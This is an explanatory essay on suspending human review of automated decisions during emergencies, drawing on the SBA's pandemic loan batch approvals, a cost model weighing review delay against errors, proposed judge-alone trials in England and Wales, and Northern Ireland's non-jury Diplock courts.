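# Suspending human review of automated decisions during emergencies

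## What human review does and what it means to suspend it

Governments and companies use computer systems to decide or recommend who gets a loan, which posts stay online and which benefit claims look suspicious. A person often checks at least some of those decisions. In an emergency, the organisation may temporarily stop these checks because cases arrive faster than people can read them.

The US Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to firms after disasters, did this in 2020. A contractor's software screened each pandemic loan application in under a second. It sent the ones it rated safe in batches of 25 to 50 to an SBA employee, who approved the whole batch and could not open the files. *Idle on EIDL Fraud* (2022), a staff report from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, estimates that up to 1.6 million applications may have gone through without anyone at the agency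 reading them. The report was written under a Democratic chair about a Republican administration, so its wording may be partisan, but the SBA's own processing director was the source for the fact that employees could not open the files.

### Automated decision, human review, suspension

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes or recommends about a case, using fixed rules or a trained model. Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) has a narrower definition, under which a decision is solely automated only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The wider definition suits emergencies better because a recommendation easily becomes the decision when nobody has time to disagree with it.

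It can also happen outside emergencies. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision but often followed the rating. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) does not class such tools as automated decision-makers, but it advises organisations to presume that decisions are automated wherever staff rely heavily on the output.

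Human review means that a person examines an individual case, with the power to change the outcome, before the decision takes effect or on appeal. A clerk who reads the file but cannot change the result is therefore not a reviewer. Engineers do not count as reviewers because they built the system. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the UK's data protection regulator takes the same view in its draft guidance, on the grounds that design work happens before any real case exists and so cannot directly influence a specific outcome.

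A suspension temporarily removes human review from a defined class of cases and is meant to end with the emergency. The EDPS uses the word differently: when it writes about "suspending" an output, it means that a person halts the system, whereas a system keeps running when review is suspended. Permanently automating a task is not a suspension. If an agency cannot tell afterwards which cases went unreviewed, it did not really define the class, and it will have trouble going back to check them.

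### Where a reviewer can stand

A reviewer can stand in front of the decision, beside the system while it runs, or behind it, hearing appeals.

When review comes before a decision takes effect, nothing happens until the reviewer agrees. Before the pandemic, the SBA required two employees to review and approve each loan. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) similarly recommends that more than one person independently check decisions such as disciplinary proceedings or the withdrawal of funds. Review at this stage gives the strongest protection, because a mistake the reviewer catches harms nobody. But every case has to wait for a reviewer, so when applications increase sharply, the wait does too unless the agency can hire more staff.

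A person watches the system's decisions as they happen and can stop one of them or all of them. The EDPS checklist calls the power to stop everything "stop-the-line" authority and says operators should be able to use it without fear of reprisal. This kind of review adds little delay, since cases don't wait for approval, but the watcher has to step in before a decision does its damage. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. The EDPS notes that in such situations human judgement helps only if the operator has enough time to react. A loan that takes days to pay out leaves far more time. Even then, watching amounts to human review only when the watcher opens individual cases. Someone looking at daily totals might notice approvals running at ten times the usual rate, but would miss any particular bad approval.

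When review comes after the decision, the reviewer hears complaints. The *Data (Use and Access) Act* requires organisations that make significant decisions solely by machine to tell people about them, and to let people make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result. The SBA inspector general's *Report 24-22* examined a process of this kind, in which loan applicants the agency did not approve could ask it to reconsider. Appeals keep the original decision fast and take up human time only when somebody objects.

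Appeals have two weaknesses. They cannot reverse some harms, such as the closure of a shop while its owner waited for an answer. People also appeal only the decisions that go against them, so an agency that relies on appeals alone will hear about its wrongful refusals but not its wrongful approvals, such as loans obtained by fraud.

### Four ways review disappears

**Removal** is the simplest kind of suspension: the organisation orders that a class of cases no longer goes to a person. The order has a date, a scope and a signature, so removal is the easiest kind to challenge and to reverse.

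In **nominal review**, a person still formally approves the decision but lacks the time, information or power to examine it. The SBA staff who approved batches lacked information. Their colleagues who handled flagged applications one by one had the files but too little time, with a target of four an hour. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for the related habit of accepting whatever the system recommends. Nominal review is arguably worse than removing the reviewer, because the organisation still records these cases as checked.

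Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, the test for most organisations is whether human involvement was meaningful. For the intelligence services, it is only whether the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An official who clicks "approve" on fifty files without opening them would probably pass the intelligence services' test and fail the general one. The general test is not easy to apply even outside emergencies. *ADM impact assessment* (2026), from the ICO, the UK regulator, reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

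**A lowered threshold** sends fewer cases to human reviewers. The threshold is the confidence score above which a system acts without asking a person. If it drops from 95 per cent to 80, staff no longer see the cases that score between the two, even though nobody has dismissed a reviewer or rewritten a procedure. The SBA did something close to this when it told its contractor to put applications into the batches even if they carried up to two fraud indicators. Because a threshold can be a single number in a settings file, lowering it is probably the easiest form of suspension to carry out without outsiders noticing. A lower threshold lets more bad applications through when the system automatically approves loans, and removes more innocent posts when it automatically deletes content.

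**Closed appeals** remove the person who would review a decision after it is made. An organisation can close appeals openly or just leave complaints unanswered. This does the most harm when nobody read the case before the decision, because that is when people most need an appeal. British law partly allows closed appeals for police and other law-enforcement bodies, under rules fully in force since 5 February 2026, according to the official text of *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). For listed reasons, including public security and national security, these bodies may withhold the usual rights to be told of a decision and to contest it. But they must then reconsider the decision themselves, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

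### Speed, reliability and legitimacy

Speed is the time from a case's arrival to when the decision takes effect, and review is only part of that time. Even with batch approval, the SBA took an average of 49 days to fund the loans it had paid out by the end of July 2020, according to SBA OIG's *Small Business Administration's Initial Disaster Assistance Response to the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2020). Anyone who defends a suspension on grounds of speed should be able to show that reviewers delayed the cases.

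Reliability is how often decisions are correct. The system can err by acting against a case it should have left alone (a wrongful action, or false positive) or by letting through a case it should have stopped (a missed case, or false negative).

An invented example shows why missed cases and wrongful actions need separate counts. Out of 1,000 loan applications, 50 are fraudulent. The system blocks 60, of which 40 are fraudulent, so it wrongly blocks 20 honest applicants and misses 10 frauds. It gets 970 decisions right, or 97 per cent. If the system were switched off and every applicant were paid, 950 decisions would be right, or 95 per cent. The overall score would barely change, but missed cases would rise from 10 to 50 and wrongful actions would fall from 20 to zero. The example also shows that the errors a reviewer can correct depend on which cases the reviewer sees. Someone who reads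 only the 60 blocked applications can clear the 20 honest applicants but will not see the 10 missed frauds.

Legitimacy is whether the people affected, and the public, accept the decision-maker's right to decide, even when a decision goes against them. A process can have legitimacy without reliability, or the reverse. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites research in which people judged algorithmic decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones. A reviewer who never changes an outcome might therefore still make a refusal easier to accept. This is troubling because nominal review can lead people to accept decisions it has done nothing to improve.

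### How far the jury comparison goes

Suspending human review of automated decisions is a recent practice, and there is little evidence about it. Suspending juries is a much older practice, used in Northern Ireland for some cases since 1973, when the authorities feared that paramilitaries would intimidate jurors. In both situations, an institution responds to a crisis by removing people with power over the outcome from a defined class of cases. It has to decide which cases belong to the class, who assigns them, and later whether the crisis is over. Trials without juries offer decades of experience with those questions.

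The comparison mostly fails on the quality of the decisions themselves. Without a jury, a trained judge still hears the witnesses, knows the law and answers for the verdict. Juries normally give no reasons, but a Northern Ireland judge who convicts without a jury must give written reasons, and the defendant can appeal. Without a human reviewer, there may be no person who has looked at an automated decision, let alone one who can explain it.

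Jurors and reviewers also have different roles. Jurors are lay people from outside the court system, while a reviewer may well work for the organisation whose decisions he or she checks, as the SBA's loan officers did. A jury decides the case itself, whereas a reviewer checks a decision that a machine has already made or proposed, and may be inclined to go along with it. Courts hear cases one at a time, while a computer system can repeat the same mistake in a huge number of cases within hours. A good record for juryless trials would therefore be weak evidence that unreviewed software is safe.

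### Three positions on review in an emergency

One view is that emergencies leave too little time for review. The SBA averaged 65,000 applications a year before the pandemic and had received more than 4.5 million by 10 April 2020. At fifteen minutes each, a pace that the inspector general associated with cursory reviews, reading them all would have taken over 1.1 million hours. That is about eight weeks of full-time work for the 3,500 or so people then in the disaster office, and businesses can fail in that time. Jovita Carranza, who ran the agency, also argued that the choice was not wholly hers. POGO's *Small Business Administration Scrambling to Stop Pandemic Loan Fraud* quotes her on "lowered guardrails required by Congress". Even the Select Subcommittee conceded that relying on automated fraud checks for speed could be defensible, though it would not defend sending applications with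 fraud indicators through unread. The argument for skipping review is strongest where delay does permanent harm and a wrong decision can be undone later, and much weaker where the money has gone to someone using a stolen identity.

Others hold that review matters most in an emergency. Designers build a system around assumptions about the conditions it will meet, and a crisis more or less by definition departs from them. For this reason, the EDPS calls human oversight essential in unforeseen situations, and warns that a system may fail to detect a case it cannot handle and refer it to a person. The people affected may also have little margin for error. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) lists ruined credit, worsened health and preventable deaths among the harms of algorithmic systems in public benefits. It calls for a human to be involved in individual decisions,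 with real power to intercede and the time and staff to use it. But an emergency uses up time and staff, and a rule that requires review without supplying either will produce only nominal review.

The remaining position is that review often catches little, so the main question is what replaces it. Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that most research finds people unable to do the job those policies give them. (*Rethinking the Loop* cites this article for the claim that oversight improves outcomes, which is close to the opposite of its argument.) Green argues that reviewers lend a false sense of security to faulty systems and then take the blame for the faults. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, adds that if there were enough workers to review every decision faithfully, they could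 make the decisions themselves without the machine. That goes too far, because an organisation can set a threshold that sends reviewers only the doubtful cases. It still follows from Clyde's point that a modest staff cannot meaningfully vouch for millions of decisions.

If Green is right, human review may protect people less than its defenders believe, so suspending it may do less harm than they expect. But this does not justify running the software alone. Green proposes institutional oversight, which would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the task, show evidence that any human check it proposes works, and win public approval before using the system. These steps take months, which an agency facing a flood of cases will not have. Under this approach, it would need to decide before the emergency begins what may run without reviewers and on what evidence.

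## Weighing the time saved against the errors let through

To decide before an emergency which cases could go without human review, an agency needs to estimate how much time suspending review would save and how many more wrong decisions would take effect. It should estimate the time first, because a suspension that saves almost no time isn't worth any extra errors.

### How much time a suspension can save

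The saving depends on how much of the total time the affected cases take up, and on how much faster they become:

overall saving = share of total time taken by the affected cases × speed-up in those cases

The time saved by suspending human review depends on how much faster the affected cases become and on their share of the office's work. If an office spends 30 per cent of its hours on disability claims, and dropping review halves the time each claim takes, the office saves 15 per cent of its hours. Even if the claims took no time, it could save no more than 30 per cent, because the other 70 per cent goes on other work. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law.

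Advocates of a faster procedure tend to quote the speed-up but not the share of the total work it applies to. A recent plan to hold more criminal trials without juries in England and Wales shows how much this omission matters. The plan was for a permanent reform, not an emergency suspension, so only its arithmetic is relevant here.

The Crown Court tries the more serious criminal cases, normally before a jury. Magistrates' courts try less serious ones without a jury, and "either-way" offences can go to either court. By the end of June 2026 the Crown Court had a backlog of nearly 81,000 cases. Almost a third of them had waited a year or longer, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026).

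Sir Brian Leveson, a former judge, had already used the Ministry of Justice's *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* to propose a new "bench division" of the Crown Court, in which a judge would sit with two magistrates and no jury. Scottish Legal News' *Senior judge calls for curbs on jury trials to ease court backlog* quotes him as saying that his reforms could make justice "at least 20 per cent faster". The government then dropped the magistrates and proposed a judge sitting alone, for either-way cases with a likely sentence of up to three years, but still used a figure of 20 per cent. The Justice Gap, a law magazine, objected that the analysis needed revising for the new arrangement. That is fair, but one person may well decide faster than three who have to agree, so a revision could raise the figure.

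In *Trial and error?*, a report for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, Rowland (2026) calculated that shortening the affected trials by 20 per cent would save "less than 2% of total court time" (quoted in Today's Family Lawyer). Since 2 per cent is a tenth of 20 per cent, those trials must take up less than a tenth of court time.

A share below 10 per cent of the Crown Court's hearing time seems about right for judge-alone trials, even though the government expected a judge alone to hear about a quarter of the trials left in that court. About a third of hearing time in 2024 went on things other than jury trials, and around three quarters of the time spent on jury trials went on serious cases that would keep their juries. That left a quarter of two thirds, or about 17 per cent, open to change, including the trials that the government meant to send to magistrates.

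The Law Gazette reported this research as showing that judge-only trials would save 2 per cent of court time, "not the 20% estimated by the government". The two figures are compatible, because the 20 per cent is the saving on each affected trial and the 2 per cent is the saving across the whole court.

The same distinction narrows the disagreement between the plan's supporters and its critics. Lord Burnett, a former Lord Chief Justice, predicted in committee that "the time saving will be enormous" if judges tried relatively low-level cases without juries, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. Ontario's attorney general also gave evidence that judge-alone trials save time. Even if both are right about the trials themselves, the court would still save very little time overall.

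### Why the real saving may be smaller

The 20 per cent figure was itself a guess. JUSTICE's *Plans To Restrict The Right To Jury Trial*, a briefing from a law reform charity that opposed the plan, objects that nobody had run a pilot and cites the Institute for Government's estimate that the saving would be 1.5 to 2.5 per cent of court time. A letter organised by the Bar Council and printed in Nation.Cymru's *David Lammy defends proposed cut in jury trials after Bar Council criticism* (2026) cites Leveson's own review for the view that the 20 per cent was "highly uncertain". Courts that already hold both kinds of trial, such as those in New South Wales, are a better guide than any forecast.

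Time saved at one stage can also be lost at another. One speaker in a debate on the bill, in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 5*, warned that judges sitting alone might take weeks or months to deliver written judgments, and that detailed reasons would give defendants more to appeal against. Suppose a trial takes eight hours instead of ten, but the judge then spends three hours writing. The courtroom is free two hours sooner, but the judge has lost an hour. That is a saving only if the court is short of courtrooms rather than judges. According to The Justice Gap, lawyers said that courtrooms were standing empty for lack of barristers and judges. If so, freeing courtrooms would achieve little.

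An agency that suspends human review saves its reviewers' time, but it may later need staff to answer complaints, recover money and reopen files. If the reviewers do that work too, the agency has mostly postponed their work. Suspending review may still be worthwhile, because an hour in the worst week of a crisis can matter more than an hour six months later, but the agency shouldn't count the postponed hours as saved.

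The other half of the government's plan, sending more cases to magistrates, had the same problem on a larger scale. Moving a case out of the Crown Court saves that court all the time the case would have taken. But the Institute for Government's *Beyond reasonable doubt?* estimates that the reforms would add 10 to 15 per cent to the workload of magistrates' courts, whose backlog was already larger than at its pandemic peak. The ministry assumed that magistrates would take four hours over the average trial, and the institute calculates that each extra hour would cut the overall saving by more than a percentage point.

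The ministry's forecast also assumed that magistrates would keep 85 to 95 per cent of trials with an expected sentence under two years. When Parliament's previous increase let them pass sentences of up to 12 months, however, they passed only around 30 per cent of the sentences between six and 12 months. (Some of those cases had started under the old limit, so the figure may be too low.) Officials who don't trust a quick route can keep using the slow one, so an agency that tells its staff to stop reviewing low-risk claims should allow in its forecast for cautious staff who may go on reviewing them.

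On 4 October 2026 the government withdrew the plan for judge-alone trials, except in technical and lengthy fraud and financial cases. The justice secretary, Alex Norris, cited the "strength of feeling" against it. He also said that dropping it would let other work on the backlog start far earlier, because the ministry would no longer have to set up a new division of the court. Quicker procedures take time to set up, so a suspension of human review that needs three months of preparation is no use in a six-week emergency unless it is prepared beforehand.

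The fraud exception makes some sense because 20 per cent of a three-month trial is more than two weeks, compared with two hours for a ten-hour trial. But there are few such long trials, so the total saving may be small. The ministry's stated reason for the exception was the burden on jurors. The Irish Times' *Britain scraps heavily criticised plans to curb jury trials after backlash* (2026) notes that a government-commissioned review had rejected the idea earlier that year.

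The rest of the bill had its third reading in the Commons on 13 October and reached its report stage in the Lords on 1 December, according to UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026). It still contains judge-only trials for technical and lengthy fraud cases, as JUSTICE explains in its guide to the bill, and still removes the defendant's right to choose a jury in either-way cases.

### From hours saved to shorter waits

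Applicants care about how long they wait for an answer, and how much a saving in staff hours shortens that wait depends on how fast the office's backlog is growing. If an office receives 1,000 cases a week and can finish 980, its backlog grows by 20 a week. Cutting the time per case by 2 per cent lets it finish 1,000, which stops the backlog from growing but doesn't clear the old cases. If the office can finish only 800, the same saving raises that to 816, and the backlog grows by 184 a week instead of 200, a difference applicants would hardly notice.

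Saving a little time on each case can stop a backlog from growing when cases arrive only slightly faster than reviewers can handle them, but it does almost nothing when they arrive much faster. Pandemic loan applications came in so quickly that minor cuts to review would not have been enough. The SBA had to remove most of the review work from most applications, find many more reviewers, or let applicants wait.

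The Crown Court could have gained more time from other changes than from judge-alone trials. Leveson recommended 130,000 sitting days a year, against 110,000 at the time, according to Russell Webster, who writes about criminal justice. Judge-alone trials would have saved 2 per cent of the 110,000, or 2,200 days, so the extra 20,000 would have added about nine times as much capacity. Today's Family Lawyer also reports that sitting hours had fallen by almost 20 per cent since 2016. In 2024 the court had to reschedule 4 per cent of its trials on the day because a lawyer was absent, according to the Institute for Government, which thinks poor productivity is a bigger problem than the number of cases. Before suspending review, an agency should look for delays that review doesn't cause, such as a payment system that keeps crashing, because removing reviewers won't shorten them.

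### How many errors review removes

Rowland also argued, in *David Lammy's proposals for judge-only trials*, that judge-only trials in almost all criminal cases would increase the risk of miscarriages of justice. That risk is hard to measure because nobody can check verdicts against a known correct answer. Errors in automated decisions are often easier to measure. A lender eventually learns that a borrower used a stolen identity, and an agency can have experienced staff review a random sample of files to estimate how often the system is wrong.

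A simple model for using such an estimate needs the system's error rate (*e*), the share of those errors that reviewers catch and correct (*c*), and the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn (*d*). People tend to forget the last of these.

errors per case without review = *e*

errors per case with review = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *d*

The first part of the second line covers the errors that reviewers miss, and the second part covers the errors that they introduce.

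If a system makes 100,000 decisions and gets 4 per cent of them wrong, it makes 4,000 errors. Reviewers who catch 60 per cent of those errors miss 1,600. If they also change 1 per cent of the 96,000 correct decisions to wrong ones, they add 960 errors, for a total of 2,560. These numbers are invented, as are the others in the table, but they show how the system's error rate and the reviewers' accuracy combine.

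| System's error rate | Errors that reviewers catch | Errors without review | Errors with review | Net errors prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 60% | 4,000 | 2,560 | 1,440 |
| 8% | 60% | 8,000 | 4,120 | 3,880 |
| 8% | 20% | 8,000 | 7,320 | 680 |
| 4% | 20% | 4,000 | 4,160 | −160 |

The second row shows an emergency that doubles the system's error rate, perhaps because applicants no longer resemble those its designers had in mind. Review prevents more than twice as many errors as before, which supports the view that review matters most in a crisis. In the third row, the same emergency has also overwhelmed the reviewers. They have so little time per file that they catch only one error in five, and review prevents just 680 errors.

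In the last row, hurried reviewers check a system that still works as well as it did before the emergency. They correct 800 errors and create 960, so the agency would make fewer mistakes without them. This could happen when a crisis brings in far more applications than staff can review carefully, but of the usual kind that the software handles well.

Review reduces the number of errors only if *e* × *c* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *d*, where *e* is the system's error rate, *c* is the share of errors reviewers catch, and *d* is the share of correct decisions they spoil. If the error rate is 4 per cent and the spoil rate is 1 per cent, reviewers have to catch more than 24 per cent of the errors. If the error rate is 8 per cent, they have to catch more than 11.5 per cent. At the same spoil rate, reviewers of a more accurate system have to catch a larger share of its errors, because more of the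 decisions they review are already correct and can only be made worse.

### Where delay and errors balance

To compare errors with delay, an agency has to put both in the same unit. Money is the obvious choice, although it fits some harms badly. A suspension breaks even when the cost of the delay it avoids equals the cost of the errors it adds:

cost of review delay per case = cost per error × [*e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *d*]

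The expression in square brackets is the number of errors that review prevents per case, or 1.44 per cent in the first row of the table. If an average error costs £1,000, review is worth £14.40 a case. Suspending review is worthwhile when waiting for a reviewer costs the average applicant more than that. Strictly, the agency should add the reviewer's pay, which suspension also saves, to the cost of the delay. The break-even cost rises to £38.80 in the emergency with capable reviewers and falls to £6.80 when they are overloaded.

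Suppose review delays each case by one day and a day's wait costs the applicant £20. On these figures, the agency should suspend review in normal times, keep it when the error rate doubles, and suspend it again when the reviewers can't cope. An agency can therefore make suspension look reasonable by understaffing its reviewers until they catch almost nothing. The calculation would be correct, but the agency should also ask what it would cost to make the review work.

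The break-even calculation assumes that every error costs the same, which can be badly wrong. In the first row, for example, 3,000 of the system's 4,000 errors might be missed frauds costing £1,000 each, and the other 1,000 might be wrongful refusals costing £5,000 each, because a refused business may close. Without review, these errors would cost £8 million. Reviewers who catch 60 per cent of both kinds would save £4.8 million. But if the reviewers are nervous about fraud, the 960 correct decisions they spoil might all be good applications that they refuse, at a cost of £4.8 million. Review would then reduce the number of errors by 1,440 without reducing their total cost.

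In the model, the system's error rate also stays the same when review stops. That is doubtful wherever people are trying to cheat, because fraudsters who learn that nobody reads the applications will probably send more fraudulent ones. If suspending review pushes the error rate from 4 to 8 per cent, the agency goes from 2,560 errors to 8,000. The extra 5,440 errors raise the break-even to £54.40, instead of £14.40. An exam-grading system faces much less of this risk, since candidates can't change their past work once they hear that no teacher will check the grade.

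The harm from delay also varies with its length. A shop with a month's cash can wait two weeks for a loan with little harm but may not survive a wait of eight. The agency should estimate how the extra days of review affect people who have already waited for everything else. Errors do less harm if the agency can undo them quickly, so a wrongly frozen account that reopens the next morning should be counted separately from a cancelled operation. Where a single error could be catastrophic, an average harm per error hides the most important risk, so the agency should take those cases out of the class before it calculates anything.

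### Whether people can catch the errors

The analysis above depends on the catch rate, and Green's critique of human oversight implies that this rate is usually low. He examines oversight at the point when an algorithm makes a specific prediction or decision, such as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score before releasing a defendant. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 23 were proposed or enacted laws and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned two controversial sets of risk-assessment tools in the United States, one for criminal justice and one for screening reports of child neglect and abuse.

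Green points out that lawmakers rarely cite evidence that oversight works. When policies do mention research on how people and algorithms interact, they usually express reservations, particularly about people relying too much on the algorithm's advice.

In the model, Green's view that people can't reliably oversee algorithms means a low *c*, a high *d*, or both. But "can't reliably" is not a number, and it matters how bad the reviewers are. Reviewers who catch a quarter of the errors are doing badly by any ordinary standard. With a 4 per cent error rate they would barely be worth having, since the minimum catch rate is then 24 per cent. With an 8 per cent error rate they would catch 2,000 errors and spoil 920 correct decisions, which is a real gain. Green's criticism is therefore strongest against the review of accurate systems in normal times, and weaker against the review of a system that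 an emergency has made less accurate, provided that the reviewers don't get worse at the same time.

Green accepts that officials need discretion for cases the rules didn't foresee, and he treats this as one of the motives for human oversight. He objects that lawmakers who wanted human judgement simply assumed that a person overseeing the machine would supply it.

Supporters of review can reply that reviewers often catch few errors because of their working conditions, and that giving someone two minutes and half the file isn't a fair test of what people can do. This is a good argument against abolishing review permanently, but a weaker one against suspending it in an emergency, when the agency may be unable to offer better conditions.

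The error count also omits some benefits of review. Someone who reads fifty applications may notice that nine give the same address, and a warning on the first day could save more money than all the individual corrections that week. The model also omits a harm, the false sense of security that Green describes. If managers trust the system more because somebody is checking it, they may put off repairing it. Both effects are hard to quantify.

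For emergency planning, Green's demand that agencies show evidence for any human check means measuring *c* and *d* in advance.

An agency could test this with old files whose right answers it knows. It would attach the system's recommendation to each file, make a known share of the recommendations wrong, and ask its own staff to review them at a normal pace and then at the pace it expects in a crisis. A second group could decide the same files without seeing any recommendation, which would show how much the recommendations sway people. The test should include plenty of correct recommendations, because small changes in the spoil rate greatly change the value of review. With 1,000 correct files and a true spoil rate of 1 per cent, chance alone could easily produce an estimate anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6 per cent. For the first row of the table, that would move the value of review from about £20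 a case to less than £9.

If only 4 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, a test with 1,000 files contains 40 errors for staff to catch. Adding errors makes the measurement more precise, but staff who keep finding mistakes will probably become more suspicious than they are at work, so the test may overstate how well they normally catch errors.

### Adding reviewers, sorting cases or stopping the system

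Suspending review is only one way to handle a queue that reviewers can't clear. The table below compares several for an emergency with 100,000 cases, of which the system gets 8 per cent wrong. It assumes that existing staff can review either 25,000 cases carefully or all 100,000 badly.

| Response | Errors that take effect | Cases that wait for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend review entirely | 8,000 | 0 |
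| Review every case in a hurry | 7,320 | 100,000 |
| Carefully review 25,000 cases picked at random | 7,030 | 25,000 |
| Carefully review the 25,000 riskiest cases | 5,200 | 25,000 |
| Add enough staff to review every case carefully | 4,120 | 100,000 |

**Adding reviewers** leaves the fewest errors. It prevents 3,200 more than hurried review, so if each error costs £1,000, it is worth doing as long as it adds less than £32 per case. Finding enough people is difficult. The Crown Court couldn't staff its courtrooms simply by opening them, and an agency can't train thousands of loan officers in a week. New reviewers may also catch fewer errors and overturn more correct decisions than the experienced staff the agency tested. Borrowing people who already know similar work, such as tax inspectors for loan applications, would partly solve these problems.

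**Sorting cases by risk** comes next, and it needs no extra staff. If the riskiest quarter of the cases contains 5,000 of the system's 8,000 errors, and reviewers catch 3,000 of those but wrongly overturn 200 of the 20,000 correct decisions they check, 5,200 errors remain. The other 75,000 cases go through immediately without review, so sorting is a partial suspension, and the agency should authorise and record it as one.

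Sorting files by risk works only if the risk score is accurate, and the score often comes from the same system that is making the mistakes. In an emergency, a model can assign high confidence to wrong decisions. If the "riskiest" quarter turned out to contain only 1,000 errors, careful review of it would leave 7,640 mistakes, more than hurried review of everything or careful review of files picked at random. As a backup, an agency could use simple rules that don't depend on the model, such as sending a person every payment above a certain size or every refusal that would leave someone without income. Such a rule may find fewer errors than a good score would, but it will find the ones that do the most harm.

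The random selection leaves fewer errors than hurried review of every case and makes a quarter as many people wait. On these figures, an agency with too few reviewers does better when they review some files carefully than when they rush through all of them. Because the files are chosen at random, the agency also gets an unbiased estimate of the system's error rate, which it would not get from hurried review or from selecting files by risk.

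**Stopping the system** means that it makes no more decisions until someone repairs it or staff can take over. It isn't in the table because the cases must still be decided later, and some of those decisions will also be wrong. Suppose a pause lets engineers bring the error rate back from 8 to 4 per cent. Without review, that lowers the expected cost of errors from £80 to £40 a case, so the pause is worthwhile if waiting costs the average applicant less than £40. Waiting probably costs more than that when a business needs a loan this week. It may cost the applicant nothing when the decision is whether to demand repayment of benefits from years ago, and the agency then has little excuse for keeping a doubtful system running.

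When an agency pauses an automated system, the default determines what happens to the cases. If the system approves loans, nobody gets a loan during the pause, whereas pausing a system that blocks fraudulent payments lets them through unless the agency freezes all payments. An agency that might pause a system in an emergency therefore has to choose the default for each class of cases in advance and estimate how much harm it would cause per day.

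## Choosing which cases go without a jury: Northern Ireland since 1973

An agency that suspends human review has to specify which cases lose it. Northern Ireland has had to make the same choice about juries since 1973. At first, the law listed certain offences, and anyone charged with one was normally tried without a jury. Since 2007, the chief prosecutor has decided case by case.

### Why the juries went

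By 1972 Northern Ireland was several years into the Troubles, a conflict between republicans, who wanted a united Ireland, loyalists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, and the British security forces. The government was holding suspected paramilitaries without trial, a practice called internment. It asked a commission under Lord Diplock, a senior judge, how to bring such people to justice "otherwise than by internment by the Executive", in the words of the commission's *Report of the Commission to Consider Legal Procedures*. In December 1972 the commission recommended suspending jury trial for terrorist offences and having a judge sit alone. The "Diplock courts" began work in 1973.

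People objected to juries because paramilitaries could threaten jurors and because jurors could side with their own community whatever the evidence said. A Times Higher Education review of a book about the courts lists both intimidation and "perverse acquittals by partisan juries" among the reasons for the change. A court can try to protect a frightened juror with a screen or by moving the trial, but neither helps with a juror who has already taken sides. The case for removing the jury altogether was therefore stronger if bias was common, but bias was harder to prove than intimidation.

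Lord Diplock heard most of his evidence in London and visited Northern Ireland only twice, both times to speak to the security forces, according to The Detail's *Non-jury trials "form of normality"*. This gave critics a reason to distrust his finding about intimidation from the start, though he may still have been right.

Removing jurors also did not help frightened witnesses. The commission itself thought that while people were too afraid to testify, the courts could not try everyone involved in terrorism, least of all those who directed it. Some detention without trial would therefore have to continue, as the government told Parliament (Hansard, *Northern Ireland the Diplock Report*).

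Some of the danger moved from jurors to judges. The Irish Republican Army (IRA), the main republican paramilitary group, murdered several judges and magistrates. On one day in September 1974 gunmen killed Martin McBirney and Rory Conaghan at their homes in Belfast, and in 1984 gunmen killed Mary Travers, the daughter of a judge, outside a church. The state can guard a few dozen judges more easily than twelve new jurors for every trial, so the change may have reduced the danger overall, but the same few families lived with it for years.

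### The list of scheduled offences

The listed crimes, called "scheduled offences", included murder, manslaughter, riot, robbery, aggravated burglary, arson, most non-fatal violence, firearms and explosives offences, and membership of a banned organisation. The charge alone determined the form of trial, so nobody had to show that a juror was in danger or that the defendant had any connection to paramilitaries.

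The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, could certify that a particular offence was not to count as scheduled, according to *Non-Jury Trials* (2024), a consultation paper from the Northern Ireland Office, the British government department that deals with the region. A robbery by ordinary criminals would go to a Diplock court unless the Attorney General took it off the list.

A list based on the charge will cover many cases. The Detail cites an estimate that non-jury courts heard almost a third of Northern Ireland's serious criminal cases over about forty years. The reported peak was 329 cases a year. In the system's last five years, long after the main paramilitary ceasefires, the average was still 64 a year.

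The list also stayed in force after some of the reasons for it no longer applied. In 2005 a Diplock court convicted Abbas Boutrab, a suspected al-Qaeda sympathiser, of having information that could help someone bomb an airliner. Northern Irish paramilitaries had little apparent reason to threaten a jury on his behalf.

Judges had to give written reasons for a conviction, which an appeal court could check, and the defendant could appeal without first asking for permission. Judges didn't have to give reasons for an acquittal, even if it was wrong.

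Giving reasons could not fully solve the problem of disputed confessions. In a jury trial, the jurors leave the room while the judge decides whether they may hear a disputed confession. A Diplock judge who ruled a confession out then had to decide the case as if he had never read it. Critics called this "intellectual gymnastics". The problem mattered because they also alleged that the courts relied on confessions that police had forced out of suspects.

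### What the verdicts can tell us

Figures quoted for 1984 to 1986 put the conviction rate at 51 per cent in Diplock courts, 49 per cent before juries in Northern Ireland and 50 per cent in England and Wales. They are weak evidence, because they are hard to trace to an official table and it isn't clear whether they include defendants who pleaded guilty.

The official figures for the system that replaced the Diplock courts are better. The Northern Ireland Office gives acquittal rates for defendants who pleaded not guilty in each year from 2007 to 2023. Judges acquitted a larger share than juries in eight of those years, a smaller share in eight, and the same share in 2008. The simple average of the yearly rates was 26 per cent for judges and 23 per cent for juries. The judges' rate rose from zero in 2020 to 57 per cent in 2021, but they dealt with only nine cases in 2020 and eight in 2021.

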